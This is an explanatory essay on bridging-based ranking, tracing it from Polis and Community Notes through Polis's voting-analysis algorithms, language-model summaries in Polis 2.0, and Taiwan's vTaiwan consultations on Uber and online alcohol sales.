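# Bridging-based ranking, from Polis and Community Notes to AI-assisted reasoning and AI alignment

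## What is bridging-based ranking, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Bridging-based ranking orders posts, comments or proposals by how much approval they get from people who usually disagree with one another. Most online services rank such items by how many clicks, likes or votes they get, no matter who those come from. Aviv Ovadya named the method in *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center in which he argued for using it in social media feeds. Two systems already in use did something similar. Polis is an online consultation tool, best known for its use in Taiwan, in which participants vote on one another's short statements. Birdwatch, now called Community Notes, lets users of Twitter (now X) write notes under misleading posts and rate one another's notes.

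### What a feed rewards

A ranking system picks the few items a person will see from a large pool. On social media platforms, statistical models usually predict how a user would respond to each candidate post, and a formula then combines the predictions into a weighted sum. The post with the highest sum goes to the top. When most of the weight falls on clicks, replies, likes and viewing time, this is called engagement-based ranking. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

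Ovadya's main concern is how feeds influence the people who produce content. Attention converts into money, status and power, so politicians, journalists and entertainers learn to make whatever feeds put at the top. For example, when YouTube switched its core measure from video views to watch time in 2012, creators had a reason to make longer videos. People also have good evolutionary reasons to notice claims that an enemy threatens their family, true or not. Divisive posts therefore draw engagement, the ranking rewards engagement with more attention, and the next round of posts is more divisive. Ovadya calls this a simplified account and concedes that researchers disagree about how much feeds contribute to division in society.

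There is good evidence that ranking by engagement favors hostile content. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users: the ten that the engagement algorithm would have shown first and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users rated both sets in mixed order. The algorithm's tweets expressed 0.24 standard deviations more hostility to the reader's political opponents (a standard deviation is the typical spread of the ratings around their average). Among political tweets, the algorithm's choices expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger. Users valued the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less than the chronological ones, although they slightly preferred its choices overall.

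It is much less clear whether this changes people's attitudes for long. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, including one that restored chronological feeds, found no significant effect on polarization. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on X. According to Nature Asia's summary, users who moved to the algorithmic feed adopted more conservative policy priorities, while moving users off it changed little. The experiment found no shift in affective polarization, meaning dislike of the other party rather than disagreement with its policies. The case for a new ranking rule therefore rests more firmly on what engagement ranking selects than on proven harm to how citizens feel about each other.

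The obvious fixes also have problems. Ovadya points out that a chronological feed is also a ranking, and that it rewards whoever posts most. Letting each user choose an algorithm may suit readers, but it does little to change what kinds of content politicians and journalists are rewarded for producing. Asking people what they want is more promising. Milli and colleagues simulated this by re-sorting each user's roughly twenty tweets by stated preference. Anger and hostility fell, but the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The pool was small and half of it came from the engagement algorithm, so a platform with millions of posts might do better. Even then, a feed ranked only by a reader's own preferences would not have to take the other side's preferences into account.

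A plain vote doesn't show whether support comes from everyone or from one large, busy faction, since the total number of likes can be the same in both cases. Birdwatch started with a strict version of this vote, requiring 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful", but researchers soon pointed out that a coordinated group could abuse it.

### From a ranking rule to "bridging systems"

Ovadya defines bridging-based ranking as "a ranking algorithm that rewards behavior that bridges divides." The definition is deliberately loose. He usually explains it more concretely as rewarding content that leads to positive interactions across diverse audiences, even when the topic is divisive. For example, one article about immigration might leave readers ranting, while another helps opponents follow each other's reasoning. An engagement-based ranker favours the first if it keeps people on the app longer.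 A bridging-based ranker also needs a model of where the population divides, which it uses to favour the second.

*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) extends the idea well beyond feeds. Ovadya and Thorburn observe that people delegate much of the choice of what to pay attention to, and they call anything that makes this choice for others an attention allocator. An allocator is bridging to the degree that it increases mutual understanding and trust across divides. By this definition, the same recommender could be strongly bridging or badly polarizing depending on how one weight is set.

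They develop the idea in three domains. The first is social media feeds, which allocate attention by ranking posts. The second is collective response systems such as Polis, which gather many people's views on a question and give prominence to the answers with wide support. The third is facilitated deliberation, such as a citizens' assembly of randomly selected members, where a skilled facilitator decides who speaks next and which proposal the group considers. A facilitator can pick up on tone and changes in breathing, while software relies on votes and clicks, but in each domain a person or a system tracks who disagrees with whom and directs attention accordingly.

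The goal is a state of society, which no program can measure directly, so a working system needs a proxy. The most important one here is what Ovadya and Thorburn call "diverse approval," meaning that people who would normally disagree approve of the same item. This is different from showing people content from the other side, which some research suggests can make hostility worse. Diverse approval also has a weakness, which is that content such as puppy videos can please everyone without improving political debate.

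### Two posts and a hundred people

In a hypothetical example, group A has 60 members and group B has 40, and the two groups usually vote against each other. All 100 members see two posts, P and Q.

| | Likes in A (of 60) | Likes in B (of 40) | Total likes | Approval in A | Approval in B | Lowest group approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post P | 54 | 2 | 56 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Post Q | 30 | 22 | 52 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

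P wins on total likes, 56 to 52. A bridging rule instead calculates each post's approval rate within each group and scores the post by its lower rate. Q wins on that score, 0.50 to 0.05. Multiplying the two rates, which is roughly what Polis does, also puts Q ahead, 0.275 to 0.045.

Engagement ranking would put Q further behind P than the totals suggest. If 19 of the 38 people in B who did not like P wrote furious replies to it, P would have 75 interactions, and a formula that counts replies in its favor would move it further ahead. A personalized feed would also put P at the top for members of A, 90% of whom like it, so most of the hundred people would see it first.

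The ranking depends on how people are divided into groups. If the same people are split by age instead, and the likes for each post are spread evenly over young and old, P scores 0.56 in both groups and Q scores 0.52, so P ranks first again even though nobody's opinion has changed. A system therefore has to tell deep political divides from harmless ones, such as the divide between librarians and people who like fishing. Ovadya and Thorburn list this among the open problems.

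### Agreement, majority, neutrality and truth

The score measures cross-group acceptability, which is approval from members of opposed groups. People can easily confuse this with three other properties that the score does not measure.

Bridging differs from majority support. X's guide to its own system says, "Community Notes doesn't work by majority rules." P has a majority of the hundred but almost no support in B. A post can also bridge the groups without a majority. If 27 members of A and 18 members of B like a post, it has only 45 likes and no majority overall or in either group, but its lowest group approval rate is 0.45, so it ranks far above P.

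Whether bridging is neutral depends on what "neutral" means. Bridging does not require posts to be politically moderate, and a harsh attack on a practice that both camps detest could score very well. Ovadya and Thorburn deny that they want to pull everyone to a homogeneous center or to end conflict. Nor is bridging free of values, since somebody chose to reward one kind of post over another. Ovadya and Thorburn also worry that bridging is too neutral in another sense. If people on the left and the right share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority, a post that flatters the prejudice will bridge the two sides. They conclude that a system may need further constraints on which kinds of agreement it rewards.

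Finally, approval across groups does not guarantee truth, since opposing groups can react favourably to the same mistake. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, who built Birdwatch, warned in *Birdwatch* (2022) that large groups of users might rate a misleading note as helpful because it fits what they already believe. A correct note can also fail if one side will not accept it. The researchers wrote that because their algorithm needs some cross-party agreement, it might in an extreme case pick good notes only on trivial topics, though in practice it had produced good notes on contentious political and health questions. Measuring how often approval and accuracy coincide therefore requires checking the notes.

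### Ovadya's answers to his critics

Some people object to bridging because it favors some posts and people over others. Ovadya answers that every ranking system does this. Even a chronological feed affects which posts people write and who succeeds, so "system neutrality is a mirage." That seems right, but it shows only that bridging is no less legitimate than the alternatives, not who has the right to choose among them. Platforms want profit, and elected politicians have an interest in rankings that keep them in office. Ovadya would leave the choice to a representative sample of the affected population, who would hear from experts and interested parties, deliberate and decide. He calls this platform democracy, and accepts that such a body might reject bridging.

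Platforms have to use some ranking rule until such a body meets. Ovadya thinks that waiting for democratic approval before changing the rule biases the decision toward the status quo, because nobody voted for engagement ranking and it has no better claim to be the default. This argument about the burden of proof is hard to fault.

Critics also fear that bridging itself would favor the status quo by muffling activists whose cause is still unpopular. The reply to this criticism is weaker, since Ovadya grants that a heavy-handed version could stifle the democratic process and calls for research on how to tell constructive conflict from destructive conflict. Extending the two-post example shows why the concern is serious. Suppose group B makes a just complaint that 36 of its 40 members support but only 3 of the 60 members of group A accept. Its approval rates are 0.90 and 0.05, the same as post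 P's. A rule that scores posts by their lowest approval rate would therefore give a minority's grievance the same score as a majority's attack, and any remedy would have to use information other than the score.

Bridging-based ranking also has to be practical. Many of the places where feeds do the most harm use languages that the platforms' software handles badly. Ovadya argues that a bridging ranker can still work there because, like an engagement ranker, it can use patterns of reaction without reading the text. The reasons he gives for companies to adopt it are a better brand, less pressure from regulators, lower moderation costs (Meta was paying one contractor more than $500 million a year) and possibly more engagement in the long run. He admits that these reasons may not persuade a manager whose pay depends on this quarter's figures.

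*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested some of these ideas in the field, using a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 American election. Taken together, five alternative rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale of warmth toward the two parties. Time spent on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day but fell on Facebook and Reddit. This mildly supports Ovadya's hope that bridging-based ranking need not hurt platforms.

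The ranking closest to Ovadya's definition did less well. It replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable, interesting and engaging. It had no statistically significant effect on polarization and reduced time spent on X. This is limited evidence against bridging, because a model's predictions of approval are a poor substitute for real votes from both sides. Ovadya also expects most of the benefit to come from politicians and journalists changing what they write, and an extension on a few thousand desktop computers gives them no reason to do so. The most successful ranking that used bridging measures also moved insults and outrage down the feed, and it reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations.

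### From Polis to the AI proposals

Polis dates from 2012. In 2013 an Australian site called YourView was already giving users credibility scores that rose when people who disagreed with them endorsed their comments. Twitter opened the Birdwatch pilot on January 25, 2021. In an interview, Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, the team traced the concept to Wikipedia's success with crowdsourcing. Ovadya's report followed in May 2022 and pointed to both Polis and Birdwatch as early examples. In October 2022 Wojcik and colleagues published the Birdwatch algorithm. They cited Polis and Ovadya but described the coining of "bridging-based ranking" as concurrent with their own work, so the algorithm and the theory were invented in parallel. They did not cite YourView, and its resemblance to Birdwatch also looks like parallel invention. Ovadya and Thorburn suggested in 2023 that the idea could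 extend to generative systems such as ChatGPT. In January 2025 Meta dropped its American fact-checking partners for a Community Notes model, as reported in Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes*. The link from Community Notes to AI is direct and documented, because members of X's team helped write *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025). *Scaling Human Judgment* proposes that AI models write notes alongside people, while human raters still decide which ones appear.

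## How does Polis find statements that opposed groups share?

A bridging score depends on knowing who usually disagrees with whom. Polis infers this from the votes people cast during a consultation, without needing to know their party, age or job, and then looks for statements that have support in every group. The software's developers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), give the fullest account of the method in *Polis*. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) has since compared the source code with the voting records of 119 Polis conversations and found some unexpected results.

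### Short statements and three buttons

The organizer of a conversation posts a question and some opening statements, a median of 23 in Gelauff's sample. Participants see one statement at a time and click agree, disagree or pass. They can also write their own statements of up to 140 characters for others to vote on, but they cannot reply to anyone. The software counts authors as agreeing with their own statements. That is usually a fair guess, although authors' other votes suggested that they disagreed with 18.5% of the statements Gelauff could test.

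Organizers choose whether new statements appear immediately or wait for a moderator's approval. About half of the conversations with a known policy required approval. When organizers let most statements in, there are soon too many for participants to vote on them all. In these open-ended conversations, the median participant voted on only 15% of the available statements. Polis therefore has to compare people who have mostly voted on different statements.

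### From votes to a map

Polis puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree vote counts as +1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. Polis generally leaves out people with fewer than seven votes, and it fills each empty cell with the average of other people's votes on that statement.

The table is still far too large to read, so Polis applies principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for reducing many columns to a few numbers per row. PCA treats each participant as a point in a space with one dimension per statement. It finds the direction in which the points spread out most, which is the main line of disagreement, and calculates each participant's position along it.

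Four invented voters and three invented statements about a ride-hailing app are enough to show the arithmetic:

| | Ban the app | Its drivers are safer | All drivers need insurance | Position on main axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +1 | −1 | +1 | 1.20 |
| Bo | +1 | −1 | +1 | 1.20 |
| Cy | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1.61 |
| Di | −1 | no vote (filled in as −0.33) | +1 | −0.79 |

PCA first subtracts each column's average. The insurance column becomes all zeros because everyone agreed. PCA then finds the weights that spread the four people out as far as possible. Here they are 0.79 for the ban, −0.62 for the safer drivers and 0 for insurance. Each person's position is the weighted sum of their adjusted votes.

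Cy and Di never disagreed, but Di sits much closer to the middle because one of Di's votes is missing. Polis fills the empty cell with the column average, which becomes zero after the subtraction. To correct for this, Polis multiplies each person's position by the square root of the total number of statements divided by the number that person voted on. For Di, that is √(3/2), or about 1.22, which moves Di from −0.79 to −0.97. Small and colleagues admit that the correction is somewhat ad hoc. It can also overshoot, because people tend to see the most divisive statements first.

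Polis then adds a second axis, at right angles to the first, that captures as much of the remaining spread as possible. Together, the two axes form a map of participants. In a 2015 consultation on Uber in Taiwan, the first axis accounted for 22% of the variation in votes and the second for 6.2%, so the map left out more than 70% of the variation. Even so, the first axis clearly separated Uber's supporters from its opponents.

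A statement that everybody accepts, like the one on insurance, has zero weight and so doesn't influence the map. Polis therefore groups people only by their disagreements and looks for agreement afterward.

### How many groups?

Polis divides the map into opinion groups with k-means, a clustering method that requires choosing the number of groups, K, in advance. The method starts with K provisional centers, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each center to the average position of its members, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Polis first forms up to 100 small clusters this way, mainly to reduce the data it must send to draw the map, and then groups those clusters. On the main axis of the example, with K set to two, Ann and Bo form one group and Cy and Di the other.

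To choose K, Polis tries values from two to five and compares their silhouette coefficients, which are high when people are close to their own group and far from the next one. For a single person, the coefficient is the average distance to the nearest other group minus the average distance to their own group's members, divided by the larger of the two. Di is 0.64 from Cy and 2.17 from Ann and Bo, which gives about 0.7 out of 1. Polis averages these values and favors the K with the highest average. A new K must have the highest average four times in a row before the display changes, so that the groups don't keep switching as votes come in.

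The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups*, a page by the nonprofit that maintains Polis, acknowledges that k-means can find only a very limited range of patterns, but says the project keeps it because its results are fairly predictable and easy to interpret. For public reporting, I think the minimum of two groups is a bigger limitation.

Because the search starts at K = 2, Polis cannot report that a population is undivided. It splits participants into at least two groups even when they are spread smoothly across the map.

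Gelauff found that 85 of 114 conversations reported exactly two groups. The number of groups also depends partly on the order in which votes arrive, because Polis starts each new calculation from the previous result, which saves computing time. When Gelauff recalculated the number from the final votes alone, it changed in 42 of 112 conversations and rose in 33 of those. Gelauff does not claim that the new numbers are better. Press coverage and official reports often lead with the number of groups as a finding about the public, and these results suggest that organizers should rerun the analysis before presenting it that way.

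### Typical statements and shared statements

Once the groups exist, Polis estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with each statement:

(1 + agrees in the group) / (2 + votes in the group)

The vote total includes passes. The added 1 and 2 keep the rate from being extreme when a group has cast few votes. A group with no votes on a statement gets a rate of 1/2, and a group with a single agree vote gets 2/3 instead of 1.

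To find statements typical of one group, Polis divides the group's agreement rate by the rate among everyone else. It then multiplies the ratio by a measure of statistical confidence, so that a high ratio based on three voters does not top the list. It does the same for disagreement, but uses disagreement to describe a group only if no statement stands out for agreement.

To find shared statements, Polis multiplies the agreement rates of all the groups together. Small and colleagues call the product group-aware consensus. Suppose that group A has 40 members, group B has 10, and all of them vote on two statements:

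| | Agrees in A | Agrees in B | Total agrees | Smoothed rate in A | Smoothed rate in B | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 30 of 40 | 8 of 10 | 38 of 50 | 31/42 = 0.74 | 9/12 = 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Statement 2 | 40 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 42 of 50 | 41/42 = 0.98 | 3/12 = 0.25 | 0.24 |

Statement 2 has more support overall, but Statement 1 scores more than twice as high. Members of group A are 3.9 times as likely as members of group B to agree with Statement 2, so it describes group A well. The two groups are almost equally likely to agree with Statement 1.

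The score is designed to give the ten members of B as much weight as the forty members of A. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, which uses a slightly different name for the same score, one small group united against a statement can keep the statement's score low even if every other group supports it unanimously. According to the same page, the score can also vary significantly with the choice of groups.

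The formula has some odd consequences. A statement that nobody has voted on scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, slightly above Statement 2. Scores also fall as the number of groups rises. 80% agreement in every group gives 0.64 with two groups but only 0.33 with five, so it makes little sense to compare scores between conversations with different numbers of groups. The formula also counts only agreement, so a statement that all fifty people reject scores close to zero, although a shared rejection is common ground too.

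### How much does the agreement mean?

Agreement is easy to find on Polis. Of the statements in Gelauff's sample with at least ten votes from people other than the statement's author, 81.7% drew more agreement than disagreement. The Computational Democracy Project's *FAQ* says that a conversation could split evenly on every statement, but that this never seems to happen.

Some statements win agreement because they avoid the dispute. In the Uber consultation, both camps put safety first but disagreed about whether Uber's drivers were safer. Small and colleagues see this as the kind of subtlety that a poll with fixed questions could have missed. Their point is reasonable, especially when the shared statement is a concrete rule, such as requiring insurance. However, a general statement like "Safety is the top priority" commits people to little.

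In *Computing consensus*, the linguistic anthropologist Connor (2026) objects to the word "consensus", arguing that Polis replaces something people achieve through discussion with a pattern that software finds in their votes. Connor corresponded with the leader of a Dutch civic association that gave up on Polis after one trial. The association saw no substantive connection between the statements Polis had identified as consensus, and its leader thought real consensus required people to talk face to face.

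The objection describes the score correctly. A high score shows that people in different groups clicked the same button, but not that any of them listened to the others or changed their minds. But Small and colleagues present the results as a map for later stages of decision-making, so the objection is strongest when an organizer stops at the list of statements.

In one experiment, people felt better represented by a summary built with a method from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, than by one from Polis. The experiment, described in a 2024 MIT thesis by Naveen Venkat that Gelauff cites, randomly assigned members of a nationally representative sample to different summaries of a deliberation.

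### Which statement comes next?

Since most people vote on a small part of the pool, much depends on which part they see. Polis draws the next statement at random, but with unequal chances. Each statement's chance is proportional to its priority:

priority = [agree rate × (1 − pass rate) × (1 + extremity) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

The agree and pass rates are smoothed and calculated across all participants, and N is the number of votes on the statement so far. Extremity is the distance from the center of the map to an imaginary person who agreed with this statement and voted on nothing else. It is large for statements that help separate the groups. The last factor falls from 9 with no votes to 3 after ten, which gives new statements a chance to be seen. If extremity is equal, a statement with no votes has about ten times the priority of one with twenty votes split evenly between agree and disagree.

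The project's FAQ says that routing favors divisive statements, but the formula also strongly favors popular ones. Gelauff calculated that after ten votes, a statement everyone agreed with has 121 times the priority of one everyone disagreed with, at equal extremity. After thirty votes, the ratio is 961.

This could disadvantage minority views. Suppose most of a statement's first 20 voters happen to come from the larger group, so only 2 of the 20 agree with it. Its priority is then about one-fortieth that of a statement with 18 agrees, unless a much higher extremity makes up the difference. Members of the smaller group who would have supported it may never see it. Group-aware consensus protects small groups when it scores the votes, but it can do little about these missing votes.

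Timing has a similar effect. People who come early miss statements that others write later, and only about 8.5% of participants return for a second session.

Polis gave every statement the same priority, instead of using the formula, until January 2018 and again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a bug. Gelauff points out that the bug created a natural experiment, which researchers can use to test how much of the agreement on Polis comes from routing if they can establish which conversations it affected.

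### Does the design stop trolls?

Polis prevents some trolling by having no reply button, so nobody can answer another participant directly, bait them into a quarrel or drag a thread off topic. Small and colleagues write that Polis has proved able to discourage trolling, but they do not measure trolling in their paper or compare Polis with a forum that allows replies.

A troll can still write an abusive statement. Routing offers some protection, because Polis soon shows a statement less often if people reject or skip it, but a few people have to see it first. Routing also makes Polis show sincere but unpopular statements less often.

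Polis conversations need human moderators to deal with profanity and hate, according to the project's FAQ. The Computational Democracy Project's *Extremism* advises moderators to leave extreme opinions in unless they are abusive or hateful, since half the population may turn out to agree with them.

In open-ended conversations, moderators rejected about 45% of all the statements that participants submitted, although they rejected 30% in the median conversation. Many of the rejected statements were probably not trolling. Gelauff found that rejected statements that had already received at least ten votes drew more passes than other statements but not significantly more disagreement. This suggests that they were more likely to be confusing or irrelevant than provocative. However, moderators may have caught the worst abuse before ten people could vote on it.

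The developers hoped that showing people the map and its common ground while they voted would help break deadlocks, but they acknowledged that no study had examined how the different displays affect behavior. Removing replies also does not stop dishonest voting. The Computational Democracy Project's *Gaming Polis* says that there are several ways to game the system and that many would be trivial to detect, but it gives no details, to avoid helping attackers.

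### What language models have added

The calculations described so far use only votes, not the text of the statements, so Polis worked in Traditional Chinese without any changes. For the same reason, the software cannot tell that two statements make the same point, or explain what a group believes. Somebody has to read the statements, which becomes hard when there are thousands.

Polis's developers worked with the AI company Anthropic to study whether language models could help moderate, facilitate and summarize conversations. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) describes pilot tests of Anthropic's model Claude on these tasks. Limits on how much text Claude could take in at once significantly reduced the quality of the results.

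A newer version, Polis 2.0, adds a map of topics. *Polis 2.0 Pipeline*, a tutorial that runs the code, shows how the map is made. A small language model converts each statement into a list of numbers, so that statements with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software then plots them on a two-dimensional map and clusters them in layers, from broad themes to narrow ones. Unlike the older map, which places people by their votes, this one places statements by their meaning, so an organizer can see which topics divide the groups and which don't.

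The project used Polis 2.0 to discuss AI with more than 1,000 Americans, recruited to match the population on most demographic measures. *Polis 2.0*, a set of slides by Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill, reports that participants cast 87,317 votes. Polis found a group of 773 people who were keen on regulation and a group of 273 who were more optimistic about AI and somewhat more worried about government overreach. Both groups wanted social media to label posts made by AI. People still did the moderation, removing about 300 statements and leaving about 1,000 written by participants.

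Other organizations have applied language models to Polis results. When Bowling Green, Kentucky, consulted its residents on a 25-year plan in early 2025, nearly 8,000 people cast more than a million votes on Polis. Afterward Sensemaker, a tool that Google's Jigsaw unit built on the Gemini model, sorted their 3,940 ideas by theme and wrote a report on where they agreed. According to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents ideas*, this took minutes, while a team would have needed days or weeks.

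A summary can combine statements into a claim that has less support than any of them, a risk that the older list of statements does not carry. The Polis 2.0 slides include a "consensus statement" on jobs, presumably drafted by a language model, with numbers that appear to refer to participants' statements. One sentence combines the view that AI is the future of technology with the view that some people will lose their jobs to it while other industries benefit. Participants voted on these views only separately. If 75% of a group agrees with each of two statements, as few as 50% may agree with both, and with three statements the minimum falls to 25%.

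Connor warns that language models will create "illusions of consensus" by producing generic text that looks like agreement. Numbered references help readers check where a sentence came from, but they cannot show whether people accept the whole sentence. An organizer could find out by adding the drafted sentence to the conversation for both groups to vote on.

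## What did vTaiwan achieve with Polis?

vTaiwan is a consultation process that volunteers and officials in Taiwan set up in 2015 to help write rules for the digital economy. Small and colleagues, who developed Polis, call it the most consequential use of their software in government. Its best-known case, on how to regulate Uber, has become the standard example of software finding agreement between opposed groups.

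### From an occupied parliament to Polis

In spring 2014, students and activists in Taiwan's Sunflower Movement occupied parliament for more than three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China. Programmers from g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community that wanted more open government, supported the protest. One of them, Audrey Tang, helped run the protesters' communications network and became Taiwan's digital minister in 2016.

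In *A Strong Democracy Is a Digital Democracy*, Tang traces vTaiwan to a g0v hackathon in December 2014, where Jaclyn Tsai, the minister in charge of technology policy, asked for a neutral platform where people could discuss policy. According to Barry's *vTaiwan* (2016), Tsai offered in return to make the results binding on the government.

The first version of vTaiwan ran on an ordinary discussion forum, not Polis. Ministries promised to answer questions within seven days, and three volunteers moderated full time. The first topic, a law for closely held companies, took three months, drew about 200 suggestions and led to new legislation. But usually only tens of people contributed, and Tang has said the process did not work for Uber, because it was legitimate only if every domestic stakeholder turned up and joined a working group.

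A co-founder of g0v had used Polis to settle a dispute among the organizers of open-source conferences, so the volunteers tried it on vTaiwan. In the new version, they first circulated a Polis conversation through Facebook advertisements and stakeholder groups. Officials and scholars then responded to the results at a public meeting, which the volunteers broadcast. Next, stakeholders met in person, with facilitators from g0v and the government. Finally, the government promised to act on the points of agreement or explain, point by point, why it could not.

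### The vote on Uber

Uber had registered in Taiwan as a data-processing business, but it recruited people without professional licenses to carry passengers in their own cars. From mid-July to mid-August 2015, vTaiwan asked whether this service, UberX, had to follow the same laws as taxis and rental cars. The consultation page, *UberX 自用車載客*, stated that the aim was to find varied groups and the opinions they shared, rather than to count people.

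Moats and Tseng, in *Sorting a Public?*, count 1,737 participants, 47,539 votes and 196 statements. Other accounts give 3,000 or more than 4,000 participants, without explaining the difference. Small and colleagues analyzed 1,238 people and 98 statements, because they left out people who cast fewer than seven votes, as well as statements that moderators removed.

Polis divided the participants into a group that favored Uber and a group that opposed it. The opponents worried about safety, weak regulation and unfair competition with taxis. Uber's supporters thought its service was better and its drivers safer. According to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018), the group against Uber was about twice as large in the first days. Moats and Tseng found that the group in favor was larger by the end.

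Uber published its own analysis of the results, *uberX 載客意見徵集分析報告*, which gives the number of voters and the overall agreement for individual statements:

| Statement (shortened) | Voters | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| The government should respond to Uber by improving how it supervises and rates taxis | 233 | 95% |
| Driver checks, passenger protection and drivers' rights all matter, but safety comes first | 471 | 94% |
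| UberX cars should carry passenger liability insurance | 555 | 92% |
| Laws should adapt to new technology | 396 | 91% |
| Transport rules should be fair and not protect vested interests | 429 | 86% |
| Something like carpooling, but with the driver charging passengers, is workable | 487 | 82% |

People agreed much less on whether the government should let UberX operate as it was. Among participants who had used Uber, 81% thought its existing protections for passengers were sufficient and that the government should let it operate, compared with 34% of those who had not.

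### What officials made of the agreement

On August 27, 2015, the transport ministry, Uber, the taxi company Taiwan Taxi and a Taipei taxi association discussed the results in public. The transcript on archive.tw (2015) shows that the vote had left much unresolved. The host presented six joint recommendations and said that some contradicted each other.

The ministry's representative said that the new rules other countries were adopting looked like the taxi rules Taiwan already had. In his view, Uber was running a transport business because it set the prices, dispatched the drivers and handled the payments. He added that most countries that had let Uber in had too few taxis, while Taiwan's cities had too many. Uber's managers then cited the 80–90% of participants who wanted new regulations as support for a new legal category for private cars. Both sides could accept "fair regulation" because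 the phrase did not settle whether that category was needed.

The meeting was more useful on insurance. The vote had shown that people wanted it, but one participant's questions revealed how little anyone in the room knew about Uber's policy. In its presentation, Uber promised NT$20 million of extra protection for passengers and third parties, and the participant kept asking which company provided it. Uber's representatives said that nobody had made a claim so far and that they had not brought the policy with them. They later agreed to send it to the minister's office.

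According to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*, Uber also agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licenses and register as taxi operators. Taiwan Taxi offered better service in exchange for prices that could vary with demand. In May 2016 the government pledged to put the points of agreement into regulation. Barry lists four:

- Taxis would no longer have to be yellow.
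- High-end taxis could operate through apps if they did not undercut metered fares.
- Apps would have to show the car, the driver, the estimated fare and the driver's rating.
- Companies would have to report each ride for tax.

These rules opened the taxi trade to apps, but they did not legalize paid rides in private cars, which 82% of voters had called workable. That figure comes from Uber's report and does not show how each group voted, so it is weak evidence of support across groups. Still, the outcome was much closer to the ministry's reading of the poll than to Uber's.

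Uber did not simply accept it. The *調查報告* of the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, records that the ministry launched its "diversified taxi" program in December 2016. A week later, an amendment raised the maximum fine for unlicensed operators from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million. Uber suspended its service in February 2017, after more than US$10 million in fines (Fortune, *Uber Will Suspend Service in Taiwan*, 2017). It returned two months later, after what it called "constructive talks" (Toh, *Uber Is Back in Taiwan After a Two-Month Suspension*, 2017). A second Control Yuan report says that it now worked with rental-car companies instead of private drivers. The dispute continued, and Shan, a Taipei Times reporter, later described thousands of Uber drivers and rental-car operators protesting another change to the transport rules, which they said favored taxi companies.

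Tang defends the result by pointing to what the law now allows. Uber became a registered taxi fleet that does not undercut metered fares, ordinary taxis gained more freedom over color and price, and people in rural areas can form cooperatives that use apps to offer rides under the same law. The consultation helped shape these gains, but it took heavy fines as well as shared opinions to make Uber comply.

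### The alcohol bill that never passed

vTaiwan's other famous success, on online alcohol sales, did not change the law. Taiwan's finance ministry had decided to legalize these sales, but talks between merchants, online platforms and groups worried about children had gone nowhere for about four years. In March 2016, about 450 people took the question up on vTaiwan. Within weeks they had recommended that only a few platforms and distributors sell alcohol, that buyers pay by credit card, and that they collect their orders from convenience stores. Colin Megill, a co-founder of Polis, told MIT Technology Review that the deadlock "resolved itself almost immediately."

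The government put the recommendations into a draft bill and sent it to parliament in late April. After the new president, Tsai Ing-wen, took office, her administration withdrew all pending bills, and the alcohol bill was never reintroduced. The Uber rules may have survived partly because the transport ministry could make many of the changes in its own regulations.

### Who counted the successes?

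Supporters often say that 80% of vTaiwan's 26 cases led to decisive government action. The figures appear in g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* (2018), a draft that vTaiwan's own contributors wrote in March of that year. The page does not list the 26 cases or define "decisive." If a draft bill counts as decisive action, the alcohol case would be a success too. Eighty percent of 26 is about 21 cases, but the page describes only three: Uber, a law that lets financial companies test new products, and a consultation on intimate images shared without consent. It does not mention any government action on the third.

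Much of the other evidence also comes from people involved in the project. Tang co-wrote the main academic account, *vTaiwan*, with Hsiao, Lin and others. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, calls the Uber consultation the first test of vTaiwan in a case study also titled *vTaiwan*, although Barry counts it as the twelfth topic. Starting with Uber leaves out the company law that vTaiwan had already helped produce without Polis.

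The results did not bind the government either, despite Jaclyn Tsai's offer. Jason Hsu, an opposition legislator who had helped create vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth." In July 2016 the premier said that all substantial national issues should go through a similar process, but the government then used vTaiwan only for questions about the digital economy, not for pensions or labor law, the two big disputes that g0v's C.L. Kao thought could have built its credibility. Kao warned that a consultation the government ignores becomes "openwashing," a show of openness with no effect on decisions. By 2018, a ruling-party legislator was saying that vTaiwan had at times nearly died.

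### What came after vTaiwan

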